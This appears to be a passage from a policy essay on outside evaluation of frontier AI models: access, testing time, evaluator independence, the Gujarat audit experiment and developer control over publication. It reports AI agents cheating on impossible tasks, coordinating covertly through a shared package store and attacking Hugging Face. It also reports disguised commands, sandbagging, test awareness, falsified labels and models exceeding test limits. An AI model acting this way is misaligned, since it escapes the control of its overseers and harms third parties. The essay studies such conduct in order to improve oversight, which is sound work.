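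Even this access had limits. In about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, an agent had disguised a command it had run, though on a small scale. There was also so much material that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They used about $400,000 worth of free computing, under unusually high query limits. An evaluator with the same documents and an ordinary customer's limits could not have got through them in six days. Because the investigators got the extra data and the extra days together, we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

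### Days before a release

Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Evaluators with so little time generally run tests they already have. They can't design a new one, adapt an old one to an unfamiliar model or repeat a test that went wrong.

Short tests can still find flaws. In its few days with Sonnet 4.5, Apollo Research found evidence of sandbagging and strong awareness of being tested. Showing that a flaw is absent takes much longer, because the evaluator has to rule out other explanations for a good result. Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception, for example, might have been due to honesty or to its awareness of being tested.

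The same difficulty was worse with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version and could see its reasoning on two of those days. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier. But in 41–51% of samples, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo Research concluded that, given this awareness and the short window, the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

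That caution seems wise given the AI Security Institute's finding that Astra made more unsanctioned attacks in simulations than earlier OpenAI models. The two results are compatible, since falsifying a label and attacking a software supply chain are different acts, but a reader who saw only one result would misjudge the trend.

An evaluator can also decline to give a verdict. In February 2026, Apollo Research declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, though its summary gives no reason. A public refusal is more informative than a weak reassurance.

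The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, judged in *Evaluation Awareness* that Apollo Research, METR and CAISI lacked the time and model access they needed for rigorous tests. Longer testing periods may require a company to delay a release and assign staff to supervise the evaluators. The model may also change so much in four weeks that the early results no longer apply. One option in UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* is to do most of the work on a proxy, a similar model that is available sooner, and use the last days to check the real one. UK AISI acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to define "similar" precisely. A proxy might also lack an unforeseen ability that the final model has.

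Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period, because evaluators need fewer samples and can avoid repeating tests whose results the developer has shared. But they also need time to read what they are given. A developer that delivers a thousand pages of documents two days before a release may improve its reputation more than it improves the evaluation.

### Testing before the final checkpoint

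More days of testing just before release would not help with harm that happens earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Axios in July 2026 that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

In September, Apollo Research argued that final-checkpoint tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, and gave three reasons why such tests are insufficient. First, the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before the public can. A misaligned model might run copies of itself without permission or interfere with the training of its successor. Second, safety also depends on things outside the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover everywhere the model runs and how staff react to a warning. Third, a model that recognises tests may behave better in them.

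The incident supports the first two reasons. On July 8 OpenAI started an experiment that ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI has to exploit known weaknesses in software. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI described as highly persistent. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents given one began looking for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

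Apollo Research's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, dated July 9, found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. Agents running on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had begun using the message board the previous evening, and they attacked Hugging Face on July 11. This doesn't necessarily make the assessment wrong, because it covered only catastrophic risk and only compared the model with others. But evaluators who test a model by itself are unlikely to discover what hundreds of copies will do when they share a storage system and object to being given impossible tasks.

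Apollo Research had also tested some pre-release checkpoints of that model, so seeing earlier versions was evidently not enough. It did not see how OpenAI was using its own models. This is a stronger argument for monitoring internal use than for running the same tests earlier. A test shortly before public release would have come too late for the internal model, or would never have happened if OpenAI didn't intend to release it.

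It is still a little too strong to say that evaluators "could not have caught" the agents' cooperation. An evaluator with enough computing power might have seen it by putting a large group of agents in a shared environment and giving them impossible tasks, though someone would have had to think of the experiment first. Apollo Research was also trying to become an embedded evaluator when it made the argument, and its preferred remedy was employee-level access. In November it began a pilot inside OpenAI that covers training and internal use, but EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that limits on access might prevent a definitive finding.

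The AI Security Institute has suggested a less demanding schedule, with tests when a model in training first outperforms earlier ones, after major changes to a released system, and when outside advances might make an existing model more dangerous. The last check would matter even for a system that passed every test at release, because a new tool can make a harmless model risky without changing the model.

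Outsiders who examine checkpoints during training are at a disadvantage because, as Apollo Research concedes, developers know far more about their own training runs than a visitor could learn. But Apollo argues that scheming is a specialised subject, and that one organisation could build expertise by studying it at several companies. An outsider could also examine secret details and publish only the conclusion, which would make a developer's claims more credible if readers trust the outsider.

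### Keeping secrets on both sides

Developers have good reasons to limit what evaluators see. The probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal details of its design, such as its size. Someone with a helpful-only model could use it to commit a crime. Records of successful attacks on a filter would help anyone who stole them get past it. An evaluator who works with several companies may also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

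Some cybersecurity tests deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure its underlying abilities, and these tests can go wrong even if everyone is honest. OpenAI disclosed that two outside partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests. It said these incidents were separate from the one at Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's own experiments. Poor containment is therefore a danger whether outsiders or a developer's staff run the tests. It justifies strict rules for the test environment, but it is a weak reason to keep outsiders away while staff run similar experiments.

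The risks also differ by type of access. Giving evaluators more time reveals no additional secrets. The developer can provide fine-tuning and some internal measurements through an API while keeping the model's weights on its own servers. It can show sensitive documents in a supervised room, close temporary accounts automatically and record what each visitor opens. Charnock and colleagues consider Access Level 2 clearly feasible for leading developers. They are more cautious about Level 3, because gradients and activations make it easier to reconstruct parts of a model.

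Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private. A developer that sees the questions in a safety test could train the model to answer them well, either on purpose or because the questions ended up in its training data. The score would then improve without the model becoming safer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that a good arrangement has to protect both sides' private information. The simplest protection for evaluators is a promise from the developer not to record their prompts, but they have to trust the developer to keep it.

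A secure enclave relies on hardware instead. It is a sealed area of a computer that even the machine's owner can't read. The hardware proves which program is running inside, a process called attestation. Both sides can inspect the program beforehand and withhold their secrets until they have that proof.

In August 2026, Google and AVERI, an institute that develops methods for auditing AI, tested a Gemini model in a way that kept the questions hidden from Google and the model's weights hidden from AVERI. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the procedure. After both sides approved the code, AVERI's encrypted prompts and Google's model weights went into an enclave at Google. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. AVERI gave Google a confidential report with a small amount of numerical data, and nobody published a safety score.

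The trial showed that two parties can run a test on a leading closed model without either exposing its secrets. AVERI received only the model's answers, so the trial did not give it a deeper level of access. In principle, an approved program could also read the model's activations inside the enclave and return only a summary, such as how often the model seemed to recognise a test. Charnock and colleagues caution that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once, and that such privacy tools need to become more efficient for very large computations.

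A statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries included secure access for independent third parties among the most urgent work on loss of control (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Better enclaves would suit tests that an evaluator can write in advance, but would be less useful for an investigation like the one at OpenAI, where the evaluators had to read widely, ask staff what a word meant and request data they hadn't known they needed.

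## Who chooses and pays the evaluators

OpenAI invited the investigators who spent six days there, and nearly everyone else with deep access is also invited by the developer. Anthropic chose METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. OpenAI chose the four organisations whose staff became its "embedded assessors" in November, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant such access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can then influence when the evaluators work, what they examine and what they publish.

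### How selection biases honest reports

A developer can get milder reports without anyone lying. Suppose it chooses from a large pool of honest evaluators. Half are strict and would raise a serious concern about 60% of models, and half are lenient and would raise one about 20% of models. If the developer picked at random every time, 40% of the reports would raise a serious concern.

Now suppose the developer invites evaluators back after a favourable report and replaces those who raise a concern with a random choice from the pool. If strict evaluators hold a share *x* of the places, they lose places to lenient ones at a rate of 0.6*x* × 0.5 and regain them at a rate of 0.2(1 − *x*) × 0.5. These rates are equal when *x* is 0.25, so in the long run strict evaluators hold a quarter of the places. The share of reports that raise a concern falls to 30%, even though no evaluator has toned down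 its reports.

A developer may have innocent reasons for inviting the same evaluators again, for example because they keep its secrets and don't waste its engineers' time. But if such evaluators also tend to be even slightly more lenient, the reports will still become milder.

Evaluators can also see which reports lead to another invitation. An evaluator who wants to test the next model may describe an uncertain finding gently, or decide that it needs more work before publication. For years, evaluators had little besides these invitations to rely on for access. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its early tests for Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and noted that it had no formal arrangements or access commitments.

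Developers also decide what outside evaluators examine. In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, listed three uses for outside assessors: checking how the developer ran its own tests, applying their own methods, or supplying expertise and labour that the developer lacks. A team that the developer hires to check its biology tests may truthfully report that the tests were sound, but it won't discover that the model deceives its users, because it wasn't hired to look for that.

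### The Gujarat experiment

No experiment has measured these effects in AI. The best evidence comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports an experiment that changed how auditors of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat got their work and pay.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had needed a yearly audit from a firm that they hired and paid themselves. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. This happened even though audit teams needed certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify firms that filed false reports.

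The researchers worked with the state regulator and used a lottery to put about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an average audit with a small margin.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
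- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced checks at plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported 7% of airborne particle readings at these plants as above the legal limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. The auditors reported 73% of readings as just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. A report of narrow compliance kept the client out of trouble and attracted less attention than a suspiciously clean one.

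Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant under the old rules and roughly 5% under the new ones. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported higher pollution at plants that had not chosen it, so the drop was not simply a result of better auditors moving to the reformed plants.

The plants with reformed audits polluted less as a result. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. The dirtiest plants had cut their emissions the most. They were most at risk of severe punishment, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

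The reform did not end false reporting. At the reformed plants, 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could quietly bribe a randomly assigned auditor if there were no spot checks, and an auditor who expected checks would still gain from a reputation for leniency if assignment weren't random.

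### What carries over to AI

The most useful result for AI is the comparison of audit firms that worked under both sets of rules, because it separates an auditor's character from her situation. The same Gujarat auditors reported honestly at one plant and falsely at another, so integrity, which evaluators' defenders often cite, cannot explain the difference. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar pattern in credit ratings. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

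We can't assume the effect is as large in AI evaluation as it was in Gujarat. Many Gujarat auditors seem to have invented their data, and there is no evidence that AI evaluators have done this. If AI evaluators are biased, the bias is more likely to affect what they choose to test and how they word their conclusions, which makes it harder to detect. In Gujarat, engineers could repeat a pollution reading ten days later with the same instruments and compare it with a legal limit. No law sets a limit for scheming, and two careful evaluators can read the same transcripts and disagree about the risk.

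A second team could still spot-check part of the work by rerunning the most important tests on the same saved version of the model. The Frontier Model Forum reports that such replication often finds errors in the original tests, though it requires a nearly identical model and full documentation, which are often hard to get. The checks would also have to be more frequent than in Gujarat. Auditors there took dozens of readings, so a 20% sample was almost certain to include some of each auditor's work. At the same rate, an evaluator who writes four reports a year would have a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of having none of them checked.

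Random assignment is harder to copy in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the study, and their work was routine. Only a few organisations can investigate whether a leading model is deceptive, and a lottery might give that job to a specialist in biological weapons. A plant in Gujarat also had to accept its assigned auditor or risk closure, whereas an AI company that admits evaluators voluntarily can turn away one it dislikes.

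### Who pays evaluators now

METR's donors include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew and Packard foundations and Britain's AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, staff imagine publishing every detail of a possible conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. METR tries to remove such conflicts and promises to disclose any that remain.

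The free computing that METR accepts is still a form of payment, since a charity could not easily buy as much as the Hugging Face investigation used. In a forum post on METR's behalf, elizabethbarnes explained that it also competes with developers for staff, because it needs people who can follow the companies' increasingly complicated safety arguments. An evaluator that refuses a developer's money may therefore employ people who could earn much more there.

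Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that Apollo generally asks clients to pay a fair market price, at least until the field has better arrangements. Apollo refuses any payment that depends on the result, along with grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. These rules prevent a developer from buying a particular conclusion, but they can't remove the evaluator's interest in a repeat contract, which was enough to bias pollution audits in Gujarat.

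According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce is a nonprofit that founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' association. Nonprofits can charge for their services, so this status doesn't show whether Transluce charges fees.

Curi reported that many companies, including the defence contractor Booz Allen, evaluate AI systems for clients. These commercial testers' incentives depend on who hires them. If the client is a bank deciding whether to buy a chatbot, the tester has a good reason to be strict, because the bank will suffer from any flaw the tester misses. If the client is the developer, the tester has the same incentives as a Gujarat auditor, unless it values its reputation more than the contract.

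Anthropic accepts that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter also rules out evaluators that have other significant business with the developer. A large consulting firm that resells a developer's models or advises clients on using them would fail that condition, but a specialist that only sells the developer evaluations, for a flat fee, would meet it, however much it relied on the fee.

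### The evaluators' donors and friends

Refusing the companies' money doesn't satisfy every critic. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced links among the forum's twelve member organisations, their donors and the AI companies. He concluded that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and has put many of them into AI risk. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the charities had similar ties to oil.

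His second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), examines AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations. By his reading, the standard covers current employment but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. He says it also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies and doesn't address evaluators' hope of future access. He illustrates the gaps with a man who leaves the AI company he founded, gives his shares to his sister and starts an evaluation group with money from his father's charity. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

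Some evaluators have personal or professional ties to developers. Curi reported that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. On that timeline, she was not judging her husband's organisation, but METR's reply does not establish whether either of them expected the appointment. An Anthropic employee also left to join METR. Companies and safety officials respond that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a developer are well suited to evaluate one.

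Bak-Coleman shows that donors and former colleagues have opportunities to influence evaluators. He does not identify a finding that they changed, and says that his point concerns public trust as well as actual influence. He is right about trust, and METR's own test supports him because it is based on what a reasonable outsider would think. The evidence about actual influence is thin and mixed. Donors who own shares in an AI company might prefer lenient reports, donors who fear that AI will kill everybody might prefer alarming ones, and some donors may both own shares and have that fear.

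Other critics suspect the evaluators of exaggerating danger. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) argues that safety groups, donors and the journalists they subsidise spread alarm to gain power over AI companies. The foundation campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, and it compares the evaluators with people who once advised social networks on disinformation. Some of its evidence, such as the fact that METR's chief executive has favoured open borders, has no bearing on what an AI agent did in a test. Its stronger point is that people who define a danger gain influence if governments then appoint them to police it. This is also true of fire inspectors, and the usual remedy is to have someone else check their work.

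In its review of Anthropic's July models, METR accepted the company's view that the catastrophic risk was low but challenged the company over the warning threshold, so the review fits neither accusation well. This is only one report, and an evaluator can be fair about one company and biased about another.

Donors probably influence the choice of subject more than the results. People who give money to prevent catastrophes will fund tests for weapons knowledge and loss of control. Fewer of them would be interested in the study by the researcher with the invented teenager, and neither METR nor Apollo Research would be an obvious place for it. If the same few donors support most evaluators, the public may get careful, honest reports on some dangers and almost none on others.

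### Taking the choice away from the developer

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would choose and pay evaluators in place of the companies. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At mid-2025 spending levels, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, about as much as large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set entry requirements and move evaluators to a different company after a fixed period. Evaluators could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

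The plan copies Gujarat's central pool and moves partway towards external assignment. It has no spot checks, but the fund could add them by paying a second team to repeat part of the work. Its reliance on voluntary contributions is a more serious weakness. The Frontier Model Forum would provide the first money, so companies that dislike a tough report could together reduce the next year's budget. METR would also have to decide whether money from a pool funded by AI companies counts as money from those companies. And paying an evaluator doesn't ensure that a company will give her access.

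In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) calls for a single body to accredit and fund evaluators. The federation argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by outsiders they select. "Entirely" is too strong, because uninvited researchers and government institutes also test models, but it is close to the truth for anything that requires inside access.

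Brundage and 47 co-authors set out the most detailed proposal. They want evaluators to disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a friendly evaluator. People moving between a developer and an evaluator, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. This would address Bak-Coleman's worry about job offers, but it would also shrink an already small supply of experts. The proposal also calls for urgent work on ways to pay evaluators that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

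Their four AI Assurance Levels indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Access levels, such as those Charnock and colleagues proposed, describe only what the evaluator could see. At the lower assurance levels, evaluators rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The table gives the authors' view of each level in January 2026.

| Level | What it involves | Recommendation or status |
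|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice | Starting point for all leading developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a look at risks across the whole company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, and a wider range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

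A published level would stop a company from presenting a three-day test as a full audit. It would not by itself make the evaluator independent, because a developer could still choose a lenient firm to carry out an AAL-2 audit. The proposal relies on accreditation and an "auditor of auditors" to address that problem. This body would be modelled on the nonprofit board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could revoke an evaluator's accreditation.

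Accreditation and rotation may not be enough, since Gujarat's auditors already had both and plants still bought false reports for less than the price of an honest audit. The system lacked regular checks of the auditors' readings. An auditor of auditors would be most useful if it had the money and access to repeat evaluators' work, and much less useful if it only inspected their qualifications. Staff at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the proposal, and these organizations would presumably be among the first to seek accreditation. Someone else should set the entry requirements, because an association of evaluators could end up keeping out its competitors.

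### The industry's case for choosing

The Frontier Model Forum argues for "fit-for-purpose" assessments. Its members want to decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders based on the model's abilities, its intended use and the assessor's skills, so that the results are most likely to be useful. A light check may be enough for a model far from any dangerous ability, while a model near a threshold may also need independent tests. The forum also points out that repeating every test takes a lot of time and computing power, that few outside organisations can do the work securely, and that a company's own staff know its systems best.

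It makes sense to vary the depth of an assessment with the risk. A minor update to a translation model doesn't need a month of white-box testing, and scarce experts should spend their time where the danger is greatest. But this doesn't show that the developer should decide how deep each assessment goes. A fund, a regulator or an insurer could also send more people to the riskier models.

Leaving the decision to the developer is circular, because the developer judges how close a model is to a dangerous threshold mainly from its own tests, then uses that judgement to decide how thoroughly outsiders should examine the model. If its tests are too weak, they will make the model look safe and a thorough outside examination seem unnecessary. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the July models concerned this kind of judgement, and outsiders learned of it only because Anthropic had let METR look.

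Developers could address this problem while still choosing the evaluators for most of their models. For a few models picked at random each year, an outside body would choose both the evaluator and the question to investigate. A developer that expected this would have less to gain from choosing only friendly evaluators for its other models.

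## Who controls what evaluators publish

Random assignment and independent funding would do the public little good if contracts still let developers decide what evaluators may publish. These contracts are rarely public, but in November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with the people who test its models before release.

### What the contracts allow

OpenAI's testers sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may use their work for research and academic publication, but not commercially, and OpenAI must approve the text in writing before they publish it. The company says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but nothing in the excerpts restricts it to those two grounds.

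The contract's broad definition of confidential information covers unreleased models, everything they output, and whatever the tester creates or discovers by using them. If a tester finds that an unreleased model deceives people, that finding is therefore confidential. The definition also covers versions and snapshots that the public doesn't have on the proposed publication date. If an evaluator tests five checkpoints and OpenAI releases only the last, the evaluator would apparently still need permission to describe what the other four did. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar bar on publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

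In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which the evaluator must protect for as long as they remain secret. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months after GPT-5.6 Sol, so a warning about either model that came out two years late would be mostly of historical interest.

The terms of the contract are also confidential, so an evaluator might be unable to tell readers what information she had agreed to withhold unless OpenAI consented.

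Many outside evaluations reach the public only as a short summary in the system card, the report that a developer publishes about a new model. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. This approval stopped Anthropic from attributing views to METR that it didn't hold. But readers can't see the draft, and an edit can make a result sound better while keeping the summary true. For example, an evaluator might truthfully write either "we found no evidence of deception" or "we did not have time to rule out deception", but the first sounds much better. METR at least published the summary on its own site, with a note explaining who had edited it.

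A redaction right gives the developer less power than a right of approval. The developer can have particular material removed, but it can't block the report or rewrite its conclusions. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR study of whether AI agents might escape control inside the companies. METR gave each company a private report and let it decide which non-public evidence could appear in the public one, but the companies had no editorial control.

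Evaluators make mistakes, so developers have a good reason to want to read drafts. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in at first misunderstood the name PHASEONE, and an OpenAI employee who read a draft might have corrected them. A right to comment is enough for this, because the evaluator can correct real errors and ignore complaints about tone.

METR's review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows how an evaluator can accept comments openly. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Anthropic was expected to revise its report, so METR wrote an updated review to match. METR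 published both reviews and recommended the original, so readers could see what it had thought of the report it first received.

### How suppression weakens a clean record

Suppose half of all new models have a serious flaw. An evaluator detects 80% of these flaws and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 500 have a flaw. She finds it in 400 and misses it in 100. The table shows what a reader can conclude about a model when no adverse report has appeared.

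| Publication rule | Flawed models without an adverse report | Sound models | Chance that a model without an adverse report is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator publishes freely | 100 | 500 | 17% |
| Developer suppresses half of adverse findings | 300 | 500 | 37.5% |
| Developer has a veto and always uses it | 500 | 500 | 50% |

If evaluators can publish freely, the lack of an adverse report lowers a reader's estimate of the chance of a flaw from 50% to about 17%. If the developer has a full veto over publication, the estimate stays at 50%.

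The same calculation works for other figures. If π is the share of models with a flaw, *d* the chance of detecting one and *q* the share of adverse findings that developers suppress, the chance that a model without an adverse report is flawed is

π(1 − *d*(1 − *q*)) / [π(1 − *d*(1 − *q*)) + 1 − π].

Better access can't make up for suppression. If the evaluator detected every flaw and could publish freely, a model without an adverse report would certainly be sound. But if developers still suppressed half of her findings, perfect detection would lower the chance that such a model is flawed only from 37.5% to 33%.

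Nobody knows how often developers suppress findings, since a successful suppression leaves no trace. Readers who assume that evaluators publish freely would put the chance of a flaw at 17% when it might be more than twice that. This uncertainty also hurts honest developers, because a company that has never suppressed a finding can't prove it, and informed readers will trust its clean record no more than anyone else's.

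### What a notice of removal restores

If evaluators had the right to say that a developer removed something, readers would recover much of the lost information. In the case where developers suppress half of adverse findings, evaluators could attach a notice to each of the 200 affected reports. If developers removed only adverse findings, readers would know that all 200 models were flawed, and the chance of a flaw in the remaining 600 would fall back to 17%. The result is similar under a full veto, with 400 notices. Readers still wouldn't know what the flaws were, but a hospital could postpone buying a model with a notice, and a journalist or regulator would know which developer to question.

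Developers also remove harmless secrets. Suppose they do so in 30% of the other 600 reports, which adds 180 notices. Of the 380 reports with a notice, 230 would concern flawed models, or about 61%. Of the 420 without one, 70 would, or about 17%, the same share as under free publication. A notice would therefore make a flaw more likely without proving one. If developers removed something from every report, the notices would be useless, and every model without a published adverse finding would again have a 37.5% chance of being flawed.

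METR's recent agreements address this problem by letting it state whether its findings depended significantly on the removed material. When a reader asked about the redactions in the GPT-5 report, METR's Lucas Sato said that none had affected the conclusions and listed what was removed: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the study of four companies, likewise states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. METR's October assessment of Anthropic's research included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

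Notices that disclose what a developer removed from an evaluator's report work only if readers know that the evaluator was free to issue them. If her contract is secret and she issues no notice, readers can't tell whether the developer removed nothing or she isn't allowed to mention what it removed.

### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Within days OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people familiar with the companies' talks with evaluators, reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication in those talks. According to the sources' timeline in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish,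 Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, and Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8.

The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both measures would protect secrets but make the evaluation harder. An engineer may be less candid about a weak safeguard when a colleague is listening. And if the ban on working at two companies at once applied to whole organisations rather than individuals, METR would struggle to repeat its comparison of four companies.

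Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decided which methods to use, what to conclude and what to publish. It kept the right to review and approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models work. New evaluators probably make more mistakes, but the company could correct those by commenting on the reports. A right of approval also puts the least established organisations in the weakest position, since they have the most to gain from another invitation and little standing to complain in public.

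OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. These terms are a clear improvement on the contracts it published in 2025, if its new contracts match this description.

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that METR staff were working in its offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasised that the company could not veto METR's conclusions, whereas *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) emphasised that it could still require redactions. Both were right, as METR's first report under the arrangement stated its main conclusions freely but left out most of the evidence behind them. Amodei had promised freedom to publish "key findings", so Anthropic could fairly say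 that it had kept his promise.

### Secrets that are also evidence

The hardest disputes are over information that would help competitors but is also needed to judge a risk. A person with knowledge of the companies' past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. One example is how AI affects the pace of a developer's own research. If AI has doubled that pace, rivals will want to know how, and anyone trying to predict when more dangerous models will arrive needs much of the same information.

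In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely to be too high than too low, but thought a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence may well have been true, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3. Readers learned of the difference because METR had seen both versions and could say how they differed.

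Anthropic's reason for the redactions in METR's October assessment is that the information could speed up other developers. That is a commercial reason, but it is also a safety reason if faster competition makes AI more dangerous. Both are reasons to remove the same material, so outsiders can't tell which one led to a particular cut.

Secrecy can also slow safety work. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, because sharing them privately is legally and socially difficult. Those documents usually lack the detail a competitor would need to copy a method and test whether it works. If a developer has found a good way to monitor its agents, a redaction that protects its lead may leave other companies' agents less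 well monitored.

Cotra also wants evaluators to publish their evidence so that other scientists can check their judgement. An evaluator who publishes only a verdict may be lenient or incompetent without anyone noticing. Her argument applies especially to METR's October assessment. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty. She accepts that complete openness is impossible. The Hugging Face report, for example, described its methods but did not include the investigators' prompts or code.

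An evaluator who has read the unredacted version of a report can also tell the public whether the redactions seem reasonable. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and its review covered the redactions in the public version. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February Risk Report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

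### What a report should state

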